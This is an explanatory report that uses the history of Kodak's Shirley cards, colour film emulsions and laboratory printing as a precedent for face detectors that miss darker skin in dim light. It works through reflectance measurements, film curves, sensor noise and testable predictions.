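# Shirley cards and colour film as a precedent for face detectors that miss darker skin in dim light

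## How film, sensors and detectors record a dark face

A Shirley card is a reference photograph of a woman that photographic laboratories used to adjust colour and density when they printed colour film. The cards date from the 1940s, and for decades the woman was always light-skinned. On the film of that era, dark faces often came out without detail, especially in poor light or beside a light face. Face detection software also makes more errors on darker skin, and writers on artificial intelligence often cite the film history to explain why. The comparison rests on the claim that film calibrated on light skin predicts which faces a detector will miss.

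In Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), Lorna Roth, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, explicitly calls the course of skin-tone reproduction in digital images "a continuation of that which began with analog Shirley cards". Engineers make the link too. *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* (2021), a survey of ways to read a pulse from video, says that makers have often optimised cameras for affluent Western and Asian buyers, and so for lighter skin, and cites an article on colour film in a footnote to that remark.

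Roth attributes the failures mostly to designers, who failed to imagine who would use their products and tested them on too few skin tones, first in film and then in software. That may well be right, but it fits almost any pattern of failure, so it is hard to check against a benchmark. The physical explanation for film is narrower. It concerns how much light a face sends to the camera and how the film responds, and it implies particular failures in particular conditions.

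### Light from the skin

Dark skin reflects less light because it contains more melanin. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* reports that the grains that carry melanin fill about 1% of the outer layer of very fair skin and 43% of that layer in very dark skin. For *The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSA)* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), laboratories in eight countries measured the reflectance of living people's skin, the share of incoming light that the skin returns. They held a small instrument with its own lamp against the skin, which compared the returned light with what a perfect white surface would return. The archive holds 15,256 readings from 2,113 people.

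Researchers usually report the result as L\*, a lightness scale on which 0 is black and 100 is white. L\* follows the eye, which responds to light unevenly, so the number needs converting before it tells a photographer anything. For all but the very darkest surfaces the formula is

L\* = 116 × (reflectance)^(1/3) − 16.

*Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean L\* of 61.2 for Caucasian participants and 39.6 for African participants, based on the archive's readings. Converting these values back to reflectance gives about 29% and 11%, so the lighter average face reflects about 2.7 times as much light as the darker one.

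Photographers measure such ratios in stops. One stop is a doubling or halving of exposure, the amount of light that reaches the film or sensor, so a factor of 2.7 is 1.4 stops. *Micropore closure time is longer following microneedle application to skin of color*, which has a smaller set of readings, reports averages of 64.7 for White participants and 40.6 for Black participants. These averages are 1.5 stops apart, a similar gap.

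Both averages cover a wide spread of readings, and in the 2026 analysis the range within two standard deviations of the African mean overlaps the corresponding Caucasian range. The readings come from ten places on the body, including the palms. The archive has no measurements of Africans living in Africa, so it probably contains few readings of the darkest skin. Still, a stop and a half is a fair estimate of the disadvantage a dark face has in a photograph before any laboratory or engineer has made a choice. The grey card, the standard target for a light meter, reflects 18% of the light that hits it. In stops, that is almost exactly midway between the two averages, so a meter set to grey does not by itself favour either face.

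### The toe of the film curve

Exposure is the brightness of the light falling on the film multiplied by the time the shutter stays open. Development darkens the film wherever light struck it, and density measures this darkening as the logarithm of how strongly the film blocks light. The film's characteristic curve plots density against the logarithm of exposure. Kodak's *Basic Photographic Sensitometry Workbook* (2006) divides the curve into three parts: a nearly flat toe at the left for a scene's shadows, a straight slope in the middle for the midtones, and a shoulder at the right for the highlights.

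The eye sees detail as differences in density between neighbouring patches, so a steeper curve preserves more detail. The workbook lists density readings for a sample film, each taken with one stop more light than the last, beginning with these seven: 0.18, 0.20, 0.28, 0.45, 0.64, 0.82, 1.01. One more stop adds about 0.19 to the density on the straight part of the curve, but only 0.02 at the bottom of the toe.

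In this example, a light face sits at the sixth reading on that curve, well up the slope, and a dark face sits 1.4 stops below it. One cheek of each face is in shade and reflects one stop less light than the other. In good light, the two cheeks differ in density by 0.18 on both faces. With two stops less light, the difference is still 0.17 on the light face but only 0.06 on the dark face. With three stops less, the differences are 0.08 and 0.01. The dark face loses contrast sooner because it starts lower on the curve and reaches the toe first.

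The sample is a single black-and-white emulsion, the light-sensitive layer whose chemistry determines how a film records tones. Colour negative film has three stacked layers of this kind, one each for red, green and blue, each with its own toe.

A preference for light skin can enter this process in two places. Chemists decide the shape of the curve when they design the emulsion, and Roth's Revista ZUM essay argues that Kodak's early formulae suited the higher reflectance of light skin. The laboratory then decides how light or dark to make the print, and technicians used the Shirley card to judge this. Printing for a light face may make a dark one muddy, which a second print can correct, but no print can restore a difference between two cheeks that the negative never recorded.

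Film also has an upper limit. *Characteristic curve*, from Australia's National Film and Sound Archive (NFSA), notes that once film reaches maximum density, it records no further differences in exposure. The span from the darkest to the brightest tone that a film or sensor can record with detail is its dynamic range. Kodak's sample curve covers a ratio of about 1,000 to 1, or ten stops. A scene whose brightest object is 60 times as bright as its darkest takes up about six stops, which leaves room for two stops of exposure error on either side. The photographer can use two of those stops to give a dark face more exposure, but this also moves a white shirt or a pale face in the same frame up towards the shoulder of the curve.

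### Photons, electrons and noise

Each pixel in a digital sensor converts photons into electrons and outputs a number proportional to the light, so the sensor's response has no toe. Instead, random variation, called noise, hides small differences in brightness in dim tones.

Part of the noise belongs to light itself. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 100 on average will collect 90 in one picture and 110 in the next. The typical scatter is the square root of the average count. The sensor's own electronics add read noise, which stays the same size however much or little light there is. A third source, dark current, consists of electrons that heat releases in the chip, and it matters mainly in long exposures. The sensor standard of the European Machine Vision Association, EMVA (2021), combines these into a signal-to-noise ratio. With one electron for every photon, and without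 dark current or the rounding of the final number, the ratio is

SNR = N / √(N + r²),

where N is the number of photons and r the read noise in electrons.

Suppose a pixel receives 400 photons from a light face and 100 from a dark face, and the read noise is 3 electrons. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 400/√409, or about 19.8, for the light face and 100/√109, or about 9.6, for the dark face. If the light drops to a sixteenth, the counts fall to 25 and 6.25, and the ratios fall to about 4.3 and 1.6. The light face keeps 22% of its original ratio, while the dark face keeps 17%.

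| Light in the room | Light face: photons | Light face: SNR | Dark face: photons | Dark face: SNR | Light SNR ÷ dark SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 400 | 19.8 | 100 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| One quarter | 100 | 9.6 | 25 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| One sixteenth | 25 | 4.3 | 6.25 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| One sixty-fourth | 6.25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

In this example the faces are two stops apart, somewhat more than the measured averages, which makes the pattern easier to see. The dark face in any row has the same figures as the light face one row further down. The sensor records a dark face in full light as it would record a light face in a quarter of that light.

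The proportional loss comes entirely from read noise. Without it, the last column would stay at 2 however dim the room became. In bright light, 3 electrons of read noise are negligible next to the random variation in the photon count, but in low light read noise can be about as large as the signal (*Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning*, 2025). Reducing read noise therefore reduces the extra penalty on dark skin. A stronger amplifier on the chip helps in the same way, since most read noise enters after the amplifier, but it adds no photons. Brightening the finished picture helps even less, because it multiplies signal and noise alike, much like reprinting a thin negative.

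EMVA defines dynamic range as the light level at which a pixel saturates divided by the level at which the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. With 3 electrons of read noise, that lower limit is about 3.5 electrons. At one sixteenth of the light, the dark face produces a signal of 6.25 electrons, less than one stop above the limit, while the light face is nearly three stops above it.

The ratios are for single pixels, and a face may cover thousands. Averaging 100 pixels multiplies the ratio by ten but loses fine detail, so a program that needs only the broad pattern of eyes, nose and mouth can still find a dark face when any one pixel is almost useless.

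### Scores, thresholds and identities

Face detection determines whether and where a picture contains a face, without identifying the person. Most current systems are learned detectors, whose rules engineers fit to labelled images instead of writing by hand. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a method for detecting objects in general, in which the program places many candidate boxes over each training image. Each box has two labels, one for the kind of object inside it and one for how far the box is from the object's true outline. Training adjusts the program until its outputs come close to those labels.

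The detector computes scores for each new picture. The neural network described in *Registration-free Face-SSD* (2019), for instance, produces a map for each of six face sizes, with a confidence score at every position for whether a face is there. A threshold then selects the positions with high scores. Because neighbouring boxes overlap, one face usually produces a cluster of high-scoring boxes, so a last step keeps the best box and discards those that overlap it heavily. In a small worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 boxes pass the threshold and the last step reduces them to two, one exactly on the centre of a face and the other within a couple of pixels of a face's centre.

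A detector misses a face when the score it gives that face falls even slightly below a threshold. Noise can cause this by hiding the edges and shading the network relies on. Engineers can lower the threshold to find more faces, but they will also get more false alarms. The usual measure of success is recall, the share of the faces present that a detector finds.

A face detector's score depends on its training images as well as on the picture. A network trained on many dark faces in dim rooms may score them well at a noise level where a network trained on bright portraits fails. A film emulsion's response curve, by contrast, stays the same whatever people photograph with it.

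Face recognition, a separate task from detection, compares a detected face with stored faces to establish identity. A characteristic error is the false match, in which the program mistakes two people for one. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that facial skin carries the most usable information at middle brightness and less towards either end of the scale. The resulting errors in that study were extra false matches between faces the software had already found. The study therefore lends some support to the idea that underexposure removes information, but it does not directly support a claim about missed faces. Benchmarks such as *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) are relevant to that claim because they measure whether detectors find the face at all.

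### Scales for skin tone

Few collections of photographs include reflectance readings, so testers use scales to sort darker faces from lighter ones. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the best-known scale in 1975 to estimate how readily skin burns and tans in ultraviolet light. It began with four types and gained two darker ones in 1988, according to *ISO TC42 process for the selection of representative skin tones*, by Wueller, Parulski and Hofmann-Sievert. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* follows a common practice in grouping types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. How skin burns and tans is a rough guide to its reflectance, and the split into two groups is rougher still, because a type III face and a type IV face may differ very little yet fall into different groups.

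The Harvard scholar Ellis Monk designed a ten-step scale for machine learning that describes how skin looks and gives more room to dark tones. Wueller and his co-authors rejected it as a source of test colours for the photography committee of the International Organization for Standardization. Its three lightest tones are lighter than most photographic paper, its colours are yellower than real skin, and only the tones in the middle matched measured spectra. Its L\* values run from 14.6 to 94.2, which the formula above converts to a span of five and a half stops. Measured skin spans a little over three stops, from two standard deviations below the African mean in the archive to two above the Caucasian mean, so one step on the Monk scale does not correspond to a fixed amount of light.

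With both scales, people usually assign the label by looking at a photograph, so the lighting can affect the label. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Skin Tone in the Wild* that a person at step 10 of the Monk scale can look like step 3 under intense light. They gave their annotators a ten-page protocol and reference pictures in several kinds of light, but two annotators chose the same step only 38.8% of the time, though they came within one step 88% of the time. This is a problem for a test of both skin tone and dim light, because a light-skinned person in a dark picture may be put in the darker-skinned group, and the effect of the lighting could then be mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

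### Five predictions

If detectors fail the way film did, five things should follow. These predictions are this report's own and do not appear in Roth or in the works on sensors and detectors.

1. **Detectors miss darker faces more often than lighter ones.** A dark face sends about a stop and a half less light, and the people who tune the system may have had light faces in mind. Wueller and his co-authors mention both causes almost in one breath: makers have trained some cameras on only certain skin types, and cameras have trouble with low light levels anyway. Nearly every account of biased detectors makes this prediction, so a success here is weak evidence for the film account in particular. The film example even suggests an exception, since in good light the dark face lost no detail at all.

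2. **Detectors miss more faces of every skin tone in dim light.** Less light pushes all tones towards the toe of the film curve, or towards the noise floor of the sensor. A detector that did equally well in dim and bright pictures would show that the comparison with film fails at its base.

3. **The gap between skin tones widens as the light falls, until detectors fail on both groups.** Suppose a detector needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. In the table it finds both faces in full light and in a quarter of the light, only the light face at one sixteenth, and neither at one sixty-fourth. Real detectors have no such sharp limit, but the rise and fall of the gap should remain. A test that uses only bright pictures, or only very dark ones, could miss the gap altogether. This prediction is more particular to the film history than a plain difference between skin tones, and it can fail even where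 that difference is real.

4. **Correct exposure for the darker face removes most of the gap.** Photographers who meter from a grey card traditionally give a dark subject one to one and a half stops more light, very close to the measured difference in reflectance. With that correction, made when someone takes the picture and not afterwards, the dark face delivers about as many photons as the light one. If a large gap remains, the likely cause is something the detector learned or failed to learn from its training images.

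5. **Age and sex matter only through brightness.** Film and sensors respond to light and to nothing else about the sitter. Some difference between men and women could still appear, since the 2026 analysis of the skin archive found that lightness varies with sex as well as with ethnicity. Among faces of equal brightness it should vanish. A detector that misses older people, or men, at the same brightness is responding to shape, hair, glasses or beards, and the history of colour film gives no warning of that.

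## Kodak's Shirley cards and colour film before the 1980s

The Shirley card cannot fully explain photographs in which a dark face shows no detail except the eyes and teeth, though popular accounts often blame it. The emulsion and the exposure determined what detail the negative recorded before any laboratory printed it. Following a roll through a laboratory helps separate the card's effects from the film's.

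### How a laboratory used the card

In the early 1950s Kodak sold almost all the colour film that Americans used, and customers sent their rolls back to Kodak for printing. In 1954 the federal government moved to break up the monopoly. Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division at the time, recalls in GBH's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014) that the company agreed to stop including printing in the price of film. Independent laboratories could then compete for the work, and Kodak built the S5, a printer small enough for them to use.

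Kodak wanted their prints to match its own, so it sent them colour prints of a studio model, Shirley Page, together with negatives of the same shots. DeMoulin's account and 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards*, an episode of a design podcast, give roughly this routine:

1. The technician developed Kodak's negative in the laboratory's own chemicals.
2. The technician put the negative in the printer and made several test prints.
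3. The technician laid these beside Kodak's print and compared the woman's skin, her clothes and the colour patches around her.
4. If her skin looked blue or her white dress yellow, the technician changed the printer's settings and tried again.
5. Once the prints matched, the technician ran customers' films through the machine on that setting.

Technicians prepared their machines this way every day, Wessling writes in *The "Shirley Card" Legacy*, an article for the National Gallery of Art in Washington. DeMoulin says it "was almost a foolproof operation."

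The main settings are the exposure time and a pack of coloured filters, which control how much red, green and blue light reaches the paper. In typical figures from a U.S. Navy photography course, a standard negative might make an excellent print with 40 units of magenta filter, 60 of yellow and an exposure of 10 seconds. The next negative, of a similar subject, might need 10 more units of magenta and 11 seconds.

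A careful printer makes corrections like these for every picture. Cho, whose father worked for more than fifteen years as a darkroom technician for the government of Alberta, stresses in *Darkroom Material* how much a printer could alter the light, colour and contrast of a print. One-hour laboratories offered fast, low-priced prints, and most of them kept the settings based on the Shirley card even when the sitter had darker skin.

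Kodak's instructions for cinema laboratories help to show that 99% Invisible goes a little too far in concluding that the printers were "effectively set for white skin". Those laboratories set their machines using a short strip of control film with a grey patch and a picture of a woman. The technician measures the patch, which represents a surface that reflects 16% of the light, and prints it to a density that Kodak specifies. Kodak adds that the woman's skin looks natural when the patch is right. The face and the patch therefore lead to the same setting, provided the film and the chemicals behave as they should, so a pale reference face does not by itself make the print wrong for anyone else.

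The card could also do harm less directly. A technician who checked only a pale face would not notice errors in the darker tones. Some laboratories used a colour analyser, which compares each new negative with the standard one and works out the correction. The Navy course warns that an analyser set on a skin tone tends to make all skin print like the skin in the standard negative, whatever the sitter's real colour. With a pale standard, that would make a dark face too light, whereas the usual complaint is that dark faces came out too dark.

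### Reference women in cinema and television

The women on cinema control film were called China Girls, a name that probably refers to porcelain. According to Roth's essay in Revista ZUM, they appeared on the leader, the strip at the start of a reel, from the late 1920s until the early 1990s. Cinema laboratories had an advantage over the one-hour shops because they corrected the printing scene by scene. In Kodak's *Set Up an Electronic Color Analyzer and Printing Control*, correcting a scene shot one stop too dark is a routine adjustment of seven steps on the printer's scale.

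Television studios used live models called Colour Girls. Jan Kasoff, a former NBC camera operator on *Saturday Night Live*, told Roth that crews first set their cameras with grey and colour cards. Finally, they matched the cameras using the skin of a Colour Girl, who stood in front of them and "was always white". This process is closer than the Shirley card to what happens in a face detector's camera, because the crew adjusted the camera itself. A bad setting directly affected the broadcast picture, and there was no negative from which to make a corrected print.

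### What a printer could repair

Three school pictures show how far printing can help. The figures are again density readings from Kodak's black-and-white sample film. A dark-skinned child's lit cheek reflects two stops less light than a light-skinned classmate's. The dark-skinned child's other cheek is in shade and one stop darker still. The laboratory's standard 10-second setting suits a cheek with a density of 0.82.

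| Picture | Classmate's lit cheek | Dark-skinned child's lit cheek | Shaded cheek | Difference between the child's cheeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child alone, one stop of extra exposure | – | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Both children, good light | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Both children, a quarter of the light | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The picture of the child alone is easy to print. The negative is thinner than the standard, so at 10 seconds about one and a half times as much light reaches the paper and the face comes out darker. If it looks too dark, the technician can shorten the time to as little as 6.6 seconds. The shape of the face remains visible because changing the time changes the exposure of both cheeks in the same proportion.

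When both children are in good light, the negative still records both faces, but no single printing time suits them both. On the negative, the dark-skinned child's cheek lets through 2.3 times as much light as the classmate's. A printing time of about 4 seconds would lighten the darker face but leave the classmate washed out. A darkroom worker can shade part of the paper by hand during the exposure, or make two prints. A machine that gives the whole sheet one exposure can't get both faces right in a single print.

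In the negative of the dim picture, the shaded cheek lets through only about 5% more light than the lit one, so a shorter printing time turns a flat black face into a flat brown one. The U.S. Army taught its photographers to recognise such negatives by their shadows, which are clear orange, the colour of the film itself, and have no detail. Filters don't help either, because in a printer they only control exposure, according to another Army lesson.

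Colour film can have another fault that printing does not correct. If one of its three layers reaches its toe before the others, the dark tones take on a tint that the light tones lack. A filter strong enough to remove the tint from a dark cheek puts the opposite tint on a white shirt. A technician who judges the print by a pale face would leave the tint on the dark cheek.

So the card matters most for the first two pictures, where the negative is good and the laboratory only has to print it carefully. The card is irrelevant to the third picture, which resembles the case of a face detector working in dim light.

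### The word "normal" and the first Shirley

Many of the cards had the word NORMAL printed on them, a detail that is now a regular part of the story. The word probably described the exposure. Bob Shanebrook, a former Kodak employee, writes in *Kodak's Shirley*, a forum thread that David Brown started, that Kodak made thousands of these negatives at "normal" exposure and at several levels of over- and underexposure. Kodak's data sheet for its Portra films lists a set of five: very under, under, normal, over and very over. Portra is a later film, so the sheet does not prove what the word meant in the 1950s. Roth takes the word as a message that white skin was the normal kind. Her point does not depend entirely on what Kodak intended, because for decades technicians who looked up "normal" saw a white woman.

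Accounts disagree on when the first card appeared and who was in it. Roth's essay dates it to the 1940s and suggests that the model worked in a Kodak office or was married to someone who did. 99% Invisible dates it to the 1950s. GBH dates it to the mid-1950s, and DeMoulin remembers Shirley Page as a studio model for Kodak's new products who sat for so many hundreds of pictures that the crew sometimes took a day off to rest her eyes. Roth wrote in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, a 2009 article on the cards quoted by Cho, that light-skinned women had been the standard in most North American laboratories "since the early part of the twentieth century".

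DeMoulin's date is the best supported, because he ties the kit to a particular printer and to the events of 1954. But it rests on one man's memory some sixty years later, and reporters from NPR, the American public radio network, searched for Page for months without finding her. The dates may also refer to different things. Before 1954 Kodak did its own printing and had no need to mail a card to outside laboratories, but its staff could well have used a reference portrait internally.

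### The school photographs

Roth came to the subject in 1995, when a dealer in industrial machinery complained about a Kodak laboratory he had bought. Whatever settings he used, dark skin came out muddy or ashen, or so black that only the eyes and teeth showed detail. Photographs of graduation classes were the worst, because photographers had often added light and exposure for the darker students, which ruined the results for the lighter ones. Kodak's printed guides did not mention that skin tones might need different treatment, so he had to learn by trial and error.

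She then interviewed technical and artistic staff at Kodak and at television networks in six countries. The story she collected that is most useful for a comparison with face detectors is about school photographs from the 1950s. Kodak had a contract for graduation pictures in Rochester, New York, its home city. Darker faces lost their contours when dark- and light-skinned children were photographed together, but the results were much better when the photographer took each child separately.

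This is close to an experiment because the film and the child's skin stayed the same, and the picture improved when the photographer could choose the light and exposure for one face. The emulsion could therefore record a dark face, but not well at an exposure that suited someone else. That supports the prediction that correct exposure removes most of the gap, though only for film, and only as far as the story is accurate.

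Roth gives two different accounts of how the children's faces came out. In the 2009 article, as Cho quotes it, the white children's faces showed detail and the darker ones did not. In the Revista ZUM essay, the lighter children were overexposed as well. If the lighter faces showed detail, the photographer had exposed for them, and a little more light might have brought out detail in all the faces. Only the second account shows a limit of the film, because losing detail in both groups at once means that its range was too narrow for the scene and no exposure would have worked.

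Photographing people one at a time did not guarantee each of them the right exposure. The photographer Ibarionex Perello told 99% Invisible about picture day at his Catholic school in South Los Angeles in the 1970s, when each child sat alone but the darker-skinned children came out in shadow. The school photographer had picked one exposure early in the day and kept it for everybody. A man who commented on the episode described an uncle in South Africa who photographed graduates with two cameras at each spot, one set for lighter skin and one for darker, because he could lose the contract over bad pictures.

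This account relies on recollections that Roth gathered in interviews some forty years after the 1950s, with no density measurements, exposure records or count of spoiled pictures to support them. At least one of her witnesses, Earl Kage, was well placed to know, since he managed Kodak's research studios. A Kodak advertisement in Business Screen (1967) shows him working on films so new that they had only code names. According to Rosie Cima's article for Priceonomics, he told Roth that photographing Black skin "was never addressed as a serious problem that I knew of". The exception he remembered was parents complaining about graduation photos. So Kodak heard about the fault early, from the people who would have seen it most clearly, but a senior man in testing did not consider it a serious problem.

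### Syreeta McFadden's pictures

The photographer Syreeta McFadden has described the same failure in pictures of her as a child. Her skin is "a mud brown" in one and "a blue black" in the next, though some of the pictures were taken within moments of one another. A portrait session her mother arranged at a shopping-mall studio went so badly that McFadden turned to black-and-white film when she took up photography, according to Open Culture's *Color Film Was Designed to Take Pictures of White People* (2018).

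Her details are better evidence of the cause than general complaints are. An emulsion does not change between two frames on the same roll, so if the same face is brown in one picture and blue-black in another a moment later, something else changed, most likely the light, the exposure or the printing. A face near the toe of the curve is especially sensitive because a small drop in exposure can leave one layer of the film underexposed before the others. Her preference for black-and-white fits this explanation, since black-and-white film cannot give a shadow the wrong colour.

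McFadden blames the emulsion, which she says manufacturers designed with lighter skin in mind. She published that account in 2014, after Roth's research had appeared, so it is good evidence of how the pictures looked but weaker evidence of the cause. She also began taking photographs in the 1990s, later than the films discussed here. Nearly all the remedies she lists address a lack of light. She positioned people carefully in the light, and bought lenses that let in more of it and films that needed less. Instructors also told her to put Vaseline on teeth and skin.

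### White skin as the standard in film research and lighting

The media scholar Brian Winston argued in the 1980s that no colour film copies nature exactly, so its makers have to choose which colours to get right, and that they chose to favour white skin. This claim is easier to check than most in this history because Kodak's researchers published a good deal on the subject at the time.

People in the trade knew that makers of colour film had to choose which colours to reproduce well. At a meeting reported in the 1951 journal of the American society of film and television engineers, a speaker named Miller explained that makers balance most commercial colour materials "to give good flesh tones", and that other colours may suffer for it, but did not specify whose skin the term meant. In *Quality of Color Reproduction* (1951), David MacAdam of Kodak described how to find the best result by varying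 the process systematically, measuring the colours, showing the pictures to people and seeing which measurements correlated with their judgements. The standard was what viewers liked, so it mattered who the viewers were and whose skin they saw.

Kodak researcher C. James Bartleson compared the colours people remember with the colours they prefer in a picture. According to Siple and Springer's (1983) summary, people remembered "natural Caucasian flesh" as yellower than it is, and preferred it that way too. Lehmann (2016), in *Color Goes Electric*, describes how Kodak brought this kind of research into product development. From 1975 its photographers built up a library of typical scenes, such as a wedding, a birthday party and a picnic. Scientists altered the colour and contrast of each scene, and interviewers in shopping malls paid people a small fee to say which version they preferred. White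 respondents tended to like skin that looked more tanned than in life, and those on the West Coast liked it rosier.

These documents support Winston on colour balance: Kodak adjusted its products to suit people's taste in colours, including the colour of white skin. They do not show that Kodak sacrificed detail in dark faces to do so. Bartleson's results are about hue, meaning whether skin looks too yellow or too pink, and a film that gives white skin a flattering hue can record shadows well or badly. The preference for tanned skin also fits poorly with the idea that makers wanted skin as pale as possible.

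Engineers were also aware of other complexions. *Color and Reflectance of Human Flesh* (1953) measured the faces, arms and hands of several people with different complexions and degrees of suntan, and used the results to work out how to set an exposure from a reading of the face. *Reproduction of Colors in Outdoor Scenes* (Macadam, 1954) measured how Kodachrome, Kodak's slide film, reproduced skin, hair, grass and sky. By the mid-1950s the industry had the means to test how its films reproduced dark skin.

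Film scholar Richard Dyer made the parallel case about lighting in his book *White* (1997). Kuchta's *The Dyer Straits of Whiteness* quotes the book's premise that white people make the most influential pictures and hardly notice that they have used themselves as the model for everyone. Times Higher Education's *White made strange* lists some of Dyer's evidence from film sets: the halo around a heroine's hair and the preference for light from the north and for carbon-arc lamps over tungsten. In a passage quoted in *Reading the Light Right*, Dyer writes that the photographic apparatus "was developed with white people in mind" and that teaching and habit continue in the same way. *Reading the Light Right* also finds that lighting manuals often treat Black and Asian skin as an adjustment to a white baseline.

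Practice on film sets is consistent with this. The director Steve McQueen told the Washington Post that Sidney Poitier sweats in *In the Heat of the Night* partly because the crew had to use so much light on him, as the film stock was not sensitive enough for his skin. But the remark equally supports the physical explanation, that crews added light because a dark face needed it.

### Physics or choice

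The main objection to Roth, Winston and Dyer is that dark skin reflects less light and film can record only a limited range of brightness, so a dark face beside a light one would come out badly whoever had designed the film.

A reader named Tom made a version of this argument in a comment on the 99% Invisible episode. He accepts that the Shirley cards were biased, but argues that cameras have to photograph beaches and streets as well as people, so their makers set the meters for a middle grey. A white beach then comes out too dark and a night scene too light. Very light and very dark skin is also badly exposed, and a badly paid school photographer will not correct for each child. Tom calls this the regrettable result of sensible decisions that had nothing to do with race.

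His argument about meters explains less than it seems to. A meter reading only a dark face indicates more exposure, as it does for a night scene, and this moves the face up the curve, away from the toe. The face is underexposed when the meter reads something lighter, such as a white wall or the rest of the class. This happens in group pictures, and one fixed exposure had much the same effect at Perello's school.

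The argument about reflectance is stronger, and some writers have understated it. The Independent's *Rambo and Iron John think pink*, a review of Dyer's book, says that black skin reflects roughly 25% less light than white skin, which would be less than half a stop, too little to matter much. The skin archive's average reflectances, 11% and 29%, put the difference at about 62%, or 1.4 stops. According to the artist Adam Broomberg, the South African government's Polaroid camera for identity photographs had a button that raised the flash by 42% for Black sitters. That is half a stop, about a third of the difference in the archive's averages.

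But a large difference in reflectance is not enough to explain the school photographs. A white shirt reflects about 90% of the light, and the shaded cheek of a child with average dark skin, one stop below the lit cheek, reflects about 5.5%, a range of about 16 to 1, or four stops. Kodak's black-and-white sample film covers ten stops, so with even light and a sensible exposure, a film like that can record every child in the class. For the photographs to fail, there must also have been harsh or dim light, an exposure chosen for the palest faces, or a colour film with a much narrower range than the sample. The dispute over the emulsion is largely about how narrow the range of early colour films was, and how much of that narrowness was unavoidable.

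Roth replies that the range was itself a choice. In a passage from her 2009 article quoted by Priceonomics, she writes that makers could have designed emulsions with "more sensitivity to the continuum of yellow, brown, and reddish skin tones" from the beginning, if they had recognised the need. At first, the staff she interviewed told her that design followed reason and science alone. She reports that key people in the industry began quietly admitting in the late 1990s that cultural discussions had also shaped the chemistry, though her essay does not name them. Her best evidence is that Kodak later improved its browns after complaints from chocolate and furniture makers.

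That shows that a better film was eventually possible and that paying customers could get one, but not that Kodak could have made it in 1955. Emulsions improved in many ways over those decades, and a wider range may have become affordable only late. Roth's case would be much stronger with a laboratory record showing that Kodak turned down a formula it could have used. The claim that the makers chose a narrow range rests on interviews and hindsight, unlike the claim that they chose a colour balance for white skin, which rests on published research.

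Jean-Luc Godard refused to shoot on Kodak film in Mozambique because he thought it was racist, but his refusal does not settle the matter either. GBH dates it to 1978 and Cho to 1977. Priceonomics specifies that the film was Kodachrome, which produces a finished positive with no negative to print. If so, Godard's complaint was an opinion about the emulsion, not backed by a test, and had nothing to do with Shirley cards.

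No law of optics required the face on the card to be white. The ordinary rules of the trade partly explain the choice. The U.S. Army's *Standard Negative and Color Printing* teaches that a standard negative should be typical of the majority of negatives a laboratory prints, and Roth told GBH that most people who bought cameras in the 1950s were white. A laboratory could follow that rule in good faith without ever checking how it printed people who were not white. Adding a second face would have meant paying a model and making room on the card. Munsell Color's *Solving Color Reproduction Issues in Photography, Printing & Television for 40 Years* describes the ColorChecker, a test chart that a group of colour experts brought out in 1976 for use in those three fields. It had one patch for light skin and one for dark.

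## How colour film and its reference cards were changed

By the early 1980s Kodak was making colour film that kept more detail in dark tones. In the usual account, the company ignored Black parents who complained about class photographs, then acted when some of its largest advertising customers complained about how chocolate and wood looked in photographs. Nearly every version goes back to Roth's interviews with Kodak staff, so the many articles that repeat it add little independent evidence.

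### Chocolate, furniture and class photographs

In Roth's essay for Revista ZUM, Kodak executives date the commercial complaints to the mid-1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company complained that its advertisements could not show the difference between milk, dark and bittersweet chocolate. Furniture makers complained that light and dark stains looked too much alike and that buyers could not tell one wood from another. Earl Kage of Kodak's research studios recalled that during the tests that followed, staff ate the chocolate after each shoot and his department "became quite fat with chocolate". Mueller quotes the remark from Roth's 2009 article in *History Of How Film & Camera Tech Evolved*.

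Parents had complained earlier. Ramirez (2020), in *How 20th Century Camera Film Captured a Snapshot of American Bias*, writes that Black mothers noticed the fault when desegregated schools began photographing their children beside white classmates, and that Kodak knew about it but dismissed it. In Roth's milder account, Kodak discussed the parents' complaints but changed its film's colours because chocolate and furniture makers had complained.

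Kage's own claim is weaker than later versions of the story. He says that "some modifications were tried" after the chocolate makers got in touch, but not what they were or which film received them. One reader of Mueller's article, a photographer for thirty years, finds it idiotic to suppose that Kodak held back shadow detail until furniture makers demanded it, since the company had wanted a wider range from the beginning. That may be true, but a company with many faults to fix has to choose which to fix first, and a large customer's complaint can raise the priority of a fault the company already knew about.

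Chocolate is easier to photograph than a child in a dim gymnasium, because an advertising photographer can light it as brightly as the film requires. If milk and dark chocolate still came out alike, the cause was probably how the film distinguished browns, not a lack of light. Roth told 99% Invisible that the old chemistry produced something like "one shade of brown". Correcting that would make dark skin look truer and keep different complexions distinct, but it would do little for a face so underexposed that it falls in the toe of the film's characteristic curve.

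The 1967 advertisement about Kage in Business Screen, published decades before Roth's interviews, helps to explain how a complaint could alter an emulsion. Kage shot a short scene with each experimental film. In the advertisement, the scene is of a "pretty girl" on a sofa who smiles on signal. Depending on the result, Kodak's researchers might change the film's speed, dyes or processing, and Kage would shoot again. The choice of subject could therefore affect the film.

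Other former employees remember Black models in these tests. Jim Lyon, a photographer who joined Kodak in the 1970s, told GBH that he began using Black models heavily and that the practice caught on quickly. In *White skin bias in old stock film*, a thread on the photography forum Photrio, a former Kodak engineer recalls test pictures from the 1960s and 1970s with up to three skin types side by side, so that one printer setting would suit them all. The sample he posted, with the faces blotted out, is weak evidence of this, because another member thought all three women had nearly the same skin tone. If these memories are right, Kodak was testing its film on Black skin in the same years as on chocolate, so the chocolate tests alone don't explain the result.

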